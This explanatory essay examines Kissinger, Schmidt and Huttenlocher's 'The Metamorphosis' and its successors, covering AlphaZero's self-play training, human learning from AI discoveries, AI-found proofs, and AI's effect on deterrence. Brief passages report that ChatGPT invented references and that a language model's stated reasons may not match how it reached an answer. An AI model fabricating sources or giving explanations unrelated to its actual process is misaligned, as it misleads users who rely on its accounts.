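# "The Metamorphosis" (2019): Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher on how AI changes knowledge, strategy and human reasoning

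## From a 2018 article to a 2021 book

*The Metamorphosis* is a short essay on artificial intelligence (AI) that Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher published in The Atlantic in August 2019. Kissinger had been national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford. Schmidt had run Google and chaired its parent company, Alphabet. Huttenlocher, a computer scientist, was the first dean of the Schwarzman College of Computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their central claim is that machines now produce results people can use but cannot explain, and that this will change how humans know things, how states deter wars and how people relate to one another.

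Kissinger made a first version of the argument alone in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a June 2018 article in The Atlantic. "The Metamorphosis" followed in 2019, written with Schmidt and Huttenlocher, and the three expanded the argument into a book, *The Age of AI: And Our Human Future*, in 2021. The Enlightenment was the movement of the 17th and 18th centuries that made human reason, rather than religious authority, the test of knowledge. The idea that AI may end that era is central to all three texts.

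These machines are products of machine learning, which means building software by fitting a model to data or experience instead of writing its rules by hand. The model is a large mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers. Engineers choose a measure of success, such as winning a game or labeling a photograph correctly, and a training procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers to improve the score. After enough rounds the model may perform very well, but its numbers are hard to translate into reasons a person would recognize.

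### How Kissinger came to the subject

In the 2018 article, Kissinger recalls attending a conference on transatlantic issues "three years ago" and nearly skipping a session on AI because it was outside his usual concerns. The speaker described a program that had learned Go, a board game about surrounding territory, by playing against itself and would soon challenge international champions. Kissinger writes that the program AlphaGo beat the world's greatest players in the months after the talk. He wondered whether human history might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not understand. Aware that he lacked technical training, he began organizing informal discussions with people from technology and the humanities.

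The date of that talk is uncertain. Three years before June 2018 would be 2015, but the Fortune article *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers* (Bove, 2023) traces Kissinger's interest in AI to the 2016 Bilderberg meeting, a private annual gathering of European and North American leaders. Bove cites a 2021 TIME interview, *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, which also gives 2016 and credits Schmidt with persuading Kissinger to attend the lecture, so the two accounts may not be independent.

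Reports from the time fit 2015 better. The Washington Times (2015) listed artificial intelligence first among that June's Bilderberg topics and named Kissinger as a reported guest. Truthdig's *What We Know (and Don't Know) About This Year's Bilderberg Meeting* quotes The Guardian's guess that Google executives, one of them from DeepMind, the laboratory that built AlphaGo, would lead the AI session. The next year, Bilderberg Meetings (2016) announced a session on "technological innovation" but none on AI by name. By then AlphaGo had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol, which is hard to reconcile with a speaker describing a challenge still to come. None of these sources explicitly identifies the talk, so they don't resolve the discrepancy, but they make 2015 the more likely year.

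When Kissinger first met Schmidt, he told him that "Google is a threat to civilization as I understand ..." according to the introduction to *Does Artificial Intelligence Herald a New Era in Human History?* (2021), a conversation between the three authors and Roger Hertog. Kissinger explained to TIME that he had not wanted one company to control the supply of information and adjust it to whatever the public found plausible. Schmidt invited him to meet Google's engineers to show him that thought and analysis went into choosing results, but the visit did not remove his fear.

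Schmidt then set up seminars of four or five people, every three or four weeks. By Kissinger's account, they brought in Huttenlocher for his technical competence toward the end of that period, and the three met every Sunday afternoon for a year to work out how to write down their ideas. According to the essay, all three had been meeting for three years by 2019, which is hard to reconcile with Huttenlocher joining so late. Kissinger saw a precedent in the professors at Harvard, MIT and Caltech who met on Saturday afternoons when nuclear weapons were new and came up with the idea of arms control. That helps explain why the essay contains many questions and few conclusions.

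### The 2018 article

Kissinger starts with the invention of the printing press in the 15th century. He writes that it allowed the search for empirical knowledge to displace church doctrine, and that an Age of Reason gradually replaced an Age of Religion. The present world order grew out of the Age of Reason, and he thinks the internet has already begun to weaken that order. People who search online retrieve facts for an immediate purpose and seldom ask about their context. Algorithms learn each user's preferences and tailor the results. Politicians, under pressure from many small groups, lose the time to reflect.

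In his view, AI goes further because it makes judgments about the future using its own methods. The article's main contrast is therefore between the Enlightenment, which began with philosophical insights that a new technology spread, and the present age, which has produced "a potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy."

The contrast is weaker than it looks because, by Kissinger's own dates, the printing press came about two centuries before the philosophy it was to spread. Printing, too, went a long time without a guiding philosophy of this kind. Kissinger made a stronger version of the argument in the TIME interview. He said that the change will be faster this time, and that Galileo and other pioneers could test their thinking against a prevailing faith, whereas today's technologists work in a world with no dominant philosophy.

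The 2018 article then names three areas of concern. One is that AI may produce results nobody intended, because it lacks the context that people bring to an instruction. Kissinger's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot meant to hold friendly conversations in the language of a 19-year-old girl, which instead made racist and sexist remarks. He concedes that some technologists blame a badly run experiment, but answers that people do not agree on what "offensive" means, so it is unclear how anyone could have defined it for the machine.

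Kissinger also worries that AI may achieve exactly what its makers intended and, in doing so, change human thought and values. In Go, human players wanted to win, but they also hoped to learn strategies they could apply elsewhere in life. AlphaGo's only purpose was to win, and it did so with moves that no human had conceived. Kissinger objects that games are also "about thinking," and that people who imitate a mathematical process as if it were thought, or simply accept its results, risk losing the capacity to think for themselves.

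His remaining concern is that AI may reach its intended goal but be unable to explain its reasons. He writes that civilizations have always had a way of explaining the world: religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the 19th century and ideology in the 20th. He asks what will become of human consciousness if AI surpasses the human power to explain. He cites AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess in hours, to show how fast this could happen, and closes by urging a presidential commission on the subject.

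The examples do not support these worries equally well. Tay failed publicly and obviously, so it is a poor model for the slow, unnoticed departures that Kissinger also fears. The Go example is ambiguous because Kissinger asks whether humans could learn the new moves now that a machine has demonstrated them. If they can, players have gained new knowledge and the game may have lost little. The worry about missing reasons depends least on any single example, and it is central to the later texts.

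### Hui's objection

The philosopher Yuk Hui replied seven months later. Hui (2019), in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, denies that the Enlightenment has ended. He argues that modern technology embodies a particular kind of rationality and way of knowing. As it spread across the world, it achieved the Enlightenment's aim of making one standard of reason universal. Faster and more capable machines therefore continue the Enlightenment "in other forms." In Hui's view, Kissinger sees a rupture only because he treats technology as a means of spreading philosophy, when it has now taken over philosophy's role.

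Hui also objects on political grounds that Kissinger leaves out colonization. European powers used navigation and weapons to colonize much of the world, so reason did not spread by intellectual means alone. Hui also points to Kissinger's undergraduate thesis at Harvard, which dealt in part with Oswald Spengler, the German theorist of Western decline. In 1931 Spengler wrote that the West had made a decisive mistake by sharing its technical knowledge with everyone else. Hui implies that Kissinger's alarm has much to do with the West losing its lead, above all to China. Kissinger may have had that motive, but his claims about machines could still be correct.

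Hui agrees with Kissinger that the Enlightenment's values could become worldwide only through technology, and that technology now develops independently and needs new thinking to direct it. He ends by calling Kissinger's statement an invitation. But he wants many technologies, rooted in different cultures' ideas of the world, whereas Kissinger asks for a single guiding philosophy.

The strength of Hui's objection depends on what "Enlightenment" means. If it means the growth of systematic, calculating knowledge, Hui is right, and machine learning directly continues it. Immanuel Kant, though, described Enlightenment in terms of the individual. Marc Rotenberg recalls Kant's motto for the movement, "Have the courage to use your own understanding," in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, his review of the 2021 book for Issues in Science and Technology. A person who accepts a correct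 answer from a machine without access to the reasons for it is not using their own understanding, however rational the technology. So Hui has a strong case against the title of the 2018 article, but a much weaker one against Kissinger's worry about results without reasons.

### The essay and its change of position

The 2019 essay builds on that worry. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher begin from the premise that the AI revolution is "unstoppable," so societies can only adapt to it. They then present AlphaZero's chess as evidence that a program can find good strategies its makers cannot explain. Next, they define what is new as the growing transfer of judgment from people to machines. They compare AI to the oracle at Delphi, whose cryptic messages people had to interpret for themselves.

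Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher then give two examples. In national security, they ask how deterrence can work if rivals cannot know what each other's AI can do. At home, people talk to digital assistants and may grow attached to them. The last part of "The Metamorphosis" compares the present to the passage from the medieval to the modern world. Kant held that truth depends partly on the structure of the human mind; the truth that AI offers is "more contingent and ambiguous," they write, because it changes as the system takes in data. They finish with a list of possible responses, from auditing AI systems to founding a field of AI ethics, and admit that they differ in how optimistic they are.

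"The Metamorphosis" reverses Kissinger's 2018 article on one point. Kissinger had written that automation "deals with means," while AI "deals with ends; it establishes its own objectives." Fourteen months later, "The Metamorphosis" said that AI has no "independently developed intent or goals" and warned against ascribing human qualities to it. The paragraph just before that statement cites the 2018 article on the transfer of judgment, but "The Metamorphosis" does not mention the disagreement.

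The later wording better describes the game-playing programs that both texts rely on. DeepMind's engineers gave AlphaGo the objective of winning, and the program found only the means. The 2018 article already contained evidence of this, as Kissinger wrote that AI "knows only one purpose: to win" and was likely to win any game assigned to it. The correction may be due to his new co-authors, a computer scientist and a former technology executive.

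The correction moves the source of the danger from machines with goals of their own to the gap between what people ask for and what machines do to achieve it, and to people's inability to see that gap. Kissinger did not settle fully on either view. In 2021 he described to TIME a war between China and the United States in which AI weapons receive an order to strike one target and "decide that something else meets these criteria even better." In that example, people supply the goal and the machine interprets it differently, which is close to what he had said about Tay.

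### The book and its reviewers

The 2021 book has seven chapters, which the psychologist V. Krishna Kumar lists in a favorable review. The first two describe the current state of AI and trace ideas of reality and reason from the Greeks and Romans through Christianity and the Enlightenment to relativity, expanding one paragraph of the essay into a history of philosophy. The third covers the history of AI from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by its performance. A chapter on "global network platforms" discusses search engines and social networks that have more users than some countries have people. In FMJ's *The Age of AI & Our Human Future*, Nancy Sanquist reports Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's complaint that societies lack even the basic vocabulary for an informed debate about these platforms, and asks why Schmidt had not raised such issues 20 years earlier. The chapter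 on security extends the essay's discussion of strategy to cyber weapons and mutual restraint. The last two chapters discuss what happens to human identity as machines take over human tasks, and how people should define their partnership with AI.

The philosophical claim also became stronger. In the 2019 essay, the authors asked of AlphaZero, "What was the reality it explored?" In the book, as Kumar quotes it, they assert that AI can explore "aspects of reality we have never known" and may never know directly.

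Several reviewers found the book thin. The reviewer for Publishers Weekly (2021) called it a "stolid and unimaginative primer" that kept returning to the same success stories, AlphaZero and the antibiotic halicin, though its questions about geopolitics seemed worth raising. Kevin Roose (2021), in *A Robot Wrote This Book Review*, found it "fairly forgettable" and had an AI program write part of his New York Times review. In the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, Sutherlin (2023), in *The Age of AI*, complained of "banal statements" accompanied by references to Descartes, Spinoza and Kant, and thought the book would have been more relevant 15 years earlier. He still allowed that it might serve as a starting point or a policy briefing. He also thought it worth reading for its questions about whether humans and AI approach the same reality from different standpoints or perceive two realities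 that only partly overlap.

Another military reviewer, Major Donald Williams Jr., disagreed. In Air University Press' *The Age of AI*, he called the book a "fascinating exploration" and praised the breadth that had irritated Sutherlin, because it let readers consider how AI changes people's idea of themselves as well as their work. Yet he too had doubts about the history. He noted that comparisons with the rise of monotheism do not establish that AI differs in kind from earlier inventions that changed human behavior, such as automatic weapons. This point is more damaging than Sutherlin's impatience, because it comes from an admirer and all three texts rest on the claim that AI has no precedent.

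Reviewers also disagreed about how much of Kissinger's original alarm had survived in the book. Rotenberg, in Issues in Science and Technology, recalled the 2018 warning that AI would make larger mistakes than humans do, and make them faster, and wrote that this sentiment was "nowhere to be found" in the book. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2021), who called the book "fascinating," did find a warning that AI will challenge the primacy of human reason. Rotenberg's verdict is a little too strong, since he credits the authors with taking disinformation seriously, but he and Nye are describing different warnings and can both be right. Doug Henwood, in The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, attributed the book's mix of optimism and alarm to the partnership, with Schmidt supplying "techno-enthusiasm" and Kissinger "central European gloom." Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman,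 in The American Prospect (2021), were harsher and treated the book as publicity for its authors' interests.

Kissinger died in 2023 at the age of 100. *Genesis*, a follow-up he had written with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, came out in November 2024. Kirkus Reviews found "astute if often oddball insights" in it.

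## Knowledge without explanation: the argument from AlphaZero

The worry about results without reasons rests mainly on one chess program. In the 2019 essay for The Atlantic, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher argue roughly as follows:

1. AlphaZero became the strongest chess player in the world without studying human games.
2. It cannot explain how it finds its moves or why they are better.
3. AI will make comparable discoveries in other fields.
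4. People will therefore come to hold knowledge that they do not understand.

The comparison with the oracle at Delphi fits AlphaZero only in part. The oracle's messages were cryptic, so a listener could not be sure what they predicted. AlphaZero's chess moves are clear, and anyone can play on from them to see whether they win, but AlphaZero gives no reason for them.

The contrast with Kant fits AlphaZero less well, because it rests on the idea that a machine's truth changes with its data. Training changed AlphaZero's estimates of which positions are winning, but the rules of chess and the facts about which positions are winning stayed the same.

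In 2019 there was little evidence that other fields would follow. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher mention driverless cars that sometimes inch forward at red lights, as human drivers do, although nobody gave them a rule for this. They ask what the cars have learned, but do not show that engineers had looked for an explanation and failed to find one.

### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program whose two main parts are a neural network, which is a model built from many layers of simple calculations, and a search procedure that looks ahead.

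The network takes a board position and outputs p and v. The list p gives a probability for each possible move and serves as a first guess at what to play. The number v estimates how the game will end, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. All the network's adjustable numbers, together written θ, start out random.

Before each move, the search explores many possible continuations. It favors moves to which the network assigns a high probability, that have led to positions with a high v, and that it has not yet tried often. The search then produces π, a new list of probabilities based on how often it tried each move. Because π takes later moves into account, it is usually a better guide than p.

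AlphaZero plays whole games against itself in this way, choosing the moves for both sides from π. The final result of a game is z, which is again −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts θ to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes bad forecasts. If the network gave v = 0.5 and the game ended in a loss, the term is (−1 − 0.5)², or 2.25. If the game ended in a win, it is only 0.25. The second term, −πᵀ log p, multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, adds up the results and reverses the sign. It is smallest when p matches π, so the network learns to guess immediately what the search took time to find. In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of the network's numbers, and the constant c sets how strongly training discourages large ones. The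 improved network guides the next round of search, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

This loop uses no human games, so the first premise holds, although people did supply the rules, the scoring and the learning procedure. The loop also produces no reasons for its moves, because the network outputs only p and v and the loss does not reward explanations.

The program overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess world champion, after four hours of training, but those hours involved a lot of computation. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialized processors to generate the games, and in that time the network trained on about 1.2 billion positions. In a 100-game match, the fully trained program won 28 games and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues say the network focused the search on the most promising lines, which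 they call arguably a more "human-like" way to search.

This fits poorly with the essay's description of AlphaZero as "playing like neither a grand master nor a preexisting program." The preprint also reports that AlphaZero discovered the 12 most popular human openings by itself and played them frequently during training. People had played each of these openings more than 100,000 times in an online database. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) write in *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's public announcement of the full results, that the program also arrived at familiar ideas about king safety and pawn structure.

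Some of AlphaZero's play was new. It gave up pieces early for advantages that appeared only much later, and placed less value on having more pieces than its opponent. Yet the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who had studied thousands of its games with Natasha Regan, saw in them a "very human sense of consistent purpose." The openings it rediscovered are evidence against the idea that it explored a reality closed to people. AlphaZero found in a few hours many of the same things that human players had found over centuries, probably because those things are features of chess.

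### The complaint about the match

The Federalist's *Save The Artificial Intelligence Party For When It Actually Becomes Intelligent*, a 2019 reply to the essay, calls AlphaZero's fame "essentially a hoax" because AlphaZero had a far more powerful processor than its opponent, Stockfish, and the match limited each move to one minute. Chess players had already made similar objections. chess24 lists criticisms that Stockfish had too little memory and an unusual number of processor cores, and that the fixed minute per move kept it from managing its own time.

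These objections to the 2017 match were fair, but DeepMind had answered most of them before the essay came out. In December 2018 the journal Science published a fuller account, Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. In the match it reports, the programs played 1,000 games, with three hours for each side and 15 extra seconds a move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in its championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings.

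The complaint about processors is harder to settle. AlphaZero used four specialized chips that Stockfish cannot use, and Silver and colleagues reply only that each program ran on the hardware it was designed for. But AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so hardware probably does not explain the whole result, and the premise that AlphaZero learned very strong chess by itself still holds.

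### What "unexplained" means

The second premise is less secure because it treats several claims as one by using the word "unexplained." The word can mean that nobody has translated the network's numbers into steps a person could follow, that the system gives no reasons with its answer, or that people cannot grasp why the answer works even after studying it.

Either of these claims can be true without the other. A player may see why a sacrifice wins by playing out the next ten moves, without knowing anything about the network that proposed it. Conversely, people wrote Stockfish's rules for evaluating a position and can read them, but nobody can follow the 70 million positions it searches each second, so machine learning is not the only source of the difficulty.

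The essay's conclusion depends on its claim about how well people can understand AlphaZero's moves. If players can work out why a move is good, a program that doesn't explain its moves leaves them with a familiar kind of puzzle. Kissinger asked in 2018 whether people could learn the machine's moves, and researchers have since tested whether they can.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along the lines it rejected. They kept a pattern only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. They then turned these patterns into chess puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

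Each grandmaster first solved some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles built on the same patterns. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

One puzzle illustrates what they had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares farther along the same diagonal, provoking a pawn move that weakened the enemy king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice possible. The idea is understandable once someone has pointed it out, though few people would have looked for it.

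The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They note that the grandmasters may simply have become more willing to look for strange moves. The teachability test also removed 97.6 percent of the candidate patterns. Some of those were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position, but the result still covers only the few that passed. Schut and colleagues admit that it is hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one pattern have in common. The grandmasters seem to have gone beyond imitation and learned to use ideas that nobody can yet fully put into words.

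Evidence from Go covers a much larger group of players. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people have played significantly better since AlphaGo. It also cites work that found changes in opening moves that look less "alien" in light of the game's history. This evidence is observational, so it shows little about how people learned or how much they understood.

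In their own experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues followed a machine's strategy through several generations of learners. The 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network whose links gained or lost them points. People tend to avoid losses, but the best strategy was to accept three losses early to reach the most valuable links. Fifteen populations contained only people, and another fifteen had three machine players in the first generation and only people after that. Each new participant chose a player from the previous generation to copy, without knowing whether that player was human.

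Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. In 9 of the 15 mixed populations, people in every later generation learned it, long after the machines had gone. In the other six, it appeared for a while and then died out. About 30 to 50 percent of the people in each later generation of the mixed populations described the strategy in writing, which means many of them knew what they were doing and why.

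The researchers had designed the task behind this result so that a good strategy would be hard to discover but easy to learn. In their pilot experiments, strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves were too complex for people to pass on. Brinkmann and colleagues give AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a real example of this problem. It predicts those shapes better than people can, but in their judgment its discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions. The strategy "take the losses first" fits into a sentence, but what AlphaFold has learned about proteins may not, so the essay's conclusion looks much stronger for AlphaFold than for chess.

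### Systems that give reasons

Unlike AlphaZero, which outputs moves, a language model can write a paragraph defending its answer. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher discussed language models in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal in 2023. They argued that Enlightenment science advanced by steps that others could test and teach, while a language model produces an answer from patterns in vast amounts of text by a process nobody knows. They concluded that complex AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding."

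The premise that the system gives no reasons no longer holds, at least on the surface, but the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. A model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, by producing likely text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes the computation behind the answer. A good explanation may still help the reader, who can check it against the facts, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

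In their Wall Street Journal article, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts on technology. One title was real but had the wrong date, and the rest were made up but convincing. Elsewhere in the article, they ask ChatGPT what it can and cannot do and print its replies without a similar check. Those replies are also generated text, so they are weak evidence about how the model works.

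Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher also predicted that people would have to justify AI's truths by "entirely different methods" from those of Enlightenment science. Mathematics is the clearest exception, because a proof can be checked in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Proofs before understanding

Mathematicians expect a proof to provide certainty about its conclusion as well as understanding. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of the profession's values, names both. In 2026, AI began to provide that certainty without the understanding.

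The Jacobian conjecture is a good example. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture held that the whole map must then be reversible too. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same point, so it is not reversible. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

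It was much less clear why such a map should exist. The mathematician Terence Tao took up that question a day later in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. He wrote that the formula at first looks like a "massive miracle", because 1,299 coefficients have to cancel while a general polynomial of that size has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

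Other mathematicians had already found a geometric explanation, which Tao rewrote in simpler terms. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. But if the two polynomials in a pair share no root, all the pairs close to it have different products. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires. The remaining step is to show that a suitable set of pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, which Tao proved by calculation, though he wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong, tries another approach, which accounts for the terms in the formula but not their coefficients.

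So people understood most of the discovery quickly. That counts against the idea that machine discoveries lie beyond human reach, though this one fits on three lines and had one of the world's best mathematicians working on it. Longer proofs may not get the same attention. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, reports that websites such as the Erdős database of mathematical problems already contain dozens of AI-generated proofs. In a substantial number of cases, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the proof. He expects that there may soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody understands well enough to explain.

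Tao attributes much of this to a mismatch of speeds. AI can generate proofs quickly and help check them, but mathematicians still have to digest a result, connect it with other work and put it into textbooks. He adds that current tools are "quite opaque about their own problem-solving process," and that polished AI prose can hide the difficult steps, whereas readers can tell from a human author's awkward passages where to slow down. This is knowledge without understanding, much as the essay predicted, but a good deal of it results from a shortage of human attention.

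Mathematicians disagree about how much is lost. Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which declares that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions that new ideas need. Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, replies in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that many mathematicians, himself included, care first about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that end. Even so, he tells a story that supports the declaration, because he learned something from attempting a proof that a machine's finished proof would not have taught him. At about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but discovered a pattern in the differences between powers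 that helped him understand polynomials years later.

Gowers is also less worried about opacity itself. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes him as saying that the total opacity some people feared "has not turned out to be the case" and that the bad writing in AI proofs is probably temporary. He is more afraid that the social structures that help mathematicians digest results will collapse.

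Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind questions whether the situation is new. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that the proof classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. That weakens the claim that AI has no precedent. But someone presumably understood each part of that proof when writing it, and there may be no such person for an AI proof.

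### Rotenberg's appeal to Kant

In Issues in Science and Technology, Rotenberg says he thinks Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher draw the wrong lesson from Kant. In their book, they use Kant's account of the limits of human knowledge to prepare readers for machines with access to a reality beyond human perception. Rotenberg replies that Kant also warned against deferring to "guardians" who impose their judgment on others. He fears a return to an age of faith, in which an "AI priesthood" asks people to accept its machines' predictions without question.

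This is a persuasive reading of Kant, but it is less damaging to the 2019 essay, which leaves people to work out what AI's results mean. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's sacrifices and the mathematicians who analyzed the Jacobian counterexample could use their own understanding without an explanation from the machine. People can also test AlphaFold's predicted shapes by experiment and decide how far to trust the program, even if they can't follow how it makes its predictions.

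Rotenberg's objection is strongest when a machine judges a person. He accuses the book of asking people to accept it without explanation when an AI refuses them credit or a job interview. A refused applicant cannot check the decision by replaying it, as one can a chess game, or by running it through a proof checker. A plausible reason written afterwards helps little if the system decided on other grounds, so in these cases people need to know how the computation reached its result.

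## The arms race and deterrence when capabilities are hidden

Opacity also matters between states, because a government has to judge its rivals' AI systems without being able to examine them. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher do not think governments can avoid this problem by stopping the technology. They write in The Atlantic that attempts to halt AI would "cede the future" to people with more courage in facing what they have invented.

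### The inevitability premise

The word "unstoppable" suggests that AI would advance even if everyone agreed to halt it. The remark about ceding the future supports a narrower claim, which amounts to an argument about a race:

1. Whoever develops AI further gains an advantage over those who stop.
2. If one country or company stops, at least one rival will continue.
3. Rivals cannot agree to stop together, because none could verify that the others had kept the agreement.
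4. Stopping therefore gives up the advantage without stopping AI.

A country that stops loses no advantage to its rivals if they stop too. If each country wants to stop but fears being the only one, a reliable way to check that the others have stopped could end the race. "The Metamorphosis" does not show that rivals would continue or that such checking is impossible.

In their 2021 book, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher apply the same reasoning to weapons. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, they write that if the United States and its allies halted work on military AI, the result "would not be a more peaceful world" but a less balanced one, in which states developed the strongest weapons with less regard for democratic accountability.

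Kissinger later offered some historical support in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, a Foreign Affairs article written with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. Kissinger and Allison (2023) write that no great power has ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. They cite the 1946 US proposal to give a United Nations authority sole possession of atomic weapons, which the Soviet Union rejected. In their view, Elon Musk's demand for a six-month pause in AI development repeats that kind of failed proposal.

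Yet the same article describes the 1972 treaty in which the two superpowers limited their missile defenses so that neither would feel a need to strike first. They did not give up the technology entirely, but the treaty shows that rivals can agree to limit something that matters to their survival. Kissinger and Allison explain that such constraints emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing. The history they describe is therefore better evidence that restraint requires verification than that restraint is impossible.

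Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman reject the premise, writing in The American Prospect (2021) that "AI is not inevitable." They argue that the book keeps saying otherwise because people have begun to notice that they have a choice. They cite campaigns against facial recognition and worker surveillance, which had already won significant victories. They add that technology companies' growth forecasts depend on AI spreading everywhere, and that a government commission chaired by Schmidt had recommended $40 billion in federal investment.

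A person who profits from a race may still describe it correctly, so those interests don't make the premise false. They are a good reason to want more than the authors' word for it, and the 2019 essay offers little more. But Whittaker and Suchman's examples concern uses of AI that a society can ban alone. A city can ban facial recognition whether or not China does, while a country that gave up military AI might be vulnerable if a rival kept developing it.

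Rotenberg's complaint in Issues in Science and Technology, which is similar in scope, is that determinism is a convenient way to assume an outcome that people could otherwise contest. He notes that many governments are trying to make AI fit human values instead of adapting to it. Societies clearly have more freedom over how they use AI than the word "unstoppable" implies.

The race argument is harder to refute. If one laboratory paused training, it would show that a developer can stop, but its competitors could carry on. A general halt would require rivals to stop together and be able to check on one another.

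### Why secrecy could undermine deterrence

If development continues, states will have to deter one another while AI helps to design their weapons. Deterrence prevents an attack by making severe retaliation likely, so a rival has to believe that the defender has both the means and the will to retaliate. Arms control supported deterrence during the Cold War because each superpower could monitor the other's arsenal. Kissinger said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021) that nuclear technology "was large and could be counted."

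Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher argue that AI changes deterrence because states can develop weapons and tactics in secret simulations, and because part of their value lies in secrecy. Cyber weapons are the clearest example. They often exploit a flaw in the target's software, which the target can repair if it learns of the weapon. According to a Hoover Institution article that restates Kissinger's views, disclosure would almost certainly make a cyber weapon useless, whereas a nuclear weapon would remain as destructive as before.

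A state that disclosed such weapons in arms-control talks would therefore give up much of their value. Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that even warning an adversary could be risky, because it might teach him about something he had not yet developed.

Governments that do not know a rival's capabilities may fear the worst and strike first. "The Metamorphosis" raises this possibility as a question, and also asks whether weapons of "unknowable potency" make conflict more or less likely.

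Deterrence never required full disclosure, so "The Metamorphosis" goes too far in claiming that "hardly any" of the old strategic principles still apply. Nuclear submarines deter an attack because a rival knows they exist but not where they are. Hidden AI capabilities threaten deterrence mainly when they might destroy a country's ability to retaliate, for example by finding those submarines or disabling the systems that transmit launch orders.

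Secrecy has no single effect on preemption, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a state would suffer a loss of 100 if its rival struck first, 40 if it struck first itself, and 0 if peace held. If its leaders believe the chance of an attack is p, the expected loss from waiting is 100p. Striking first therefore has the lower expected loss when p is above 40 percent.

If the leaders suspect that the rival has hidden defenses that would raise the loss from striking first to 70, the threshold rises to 70 percent and they have more reason to wait. If they instead suspect a hidden weapon that would raise the loss from suffering a first strike to 200, while the loss from striking first stays at 40, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

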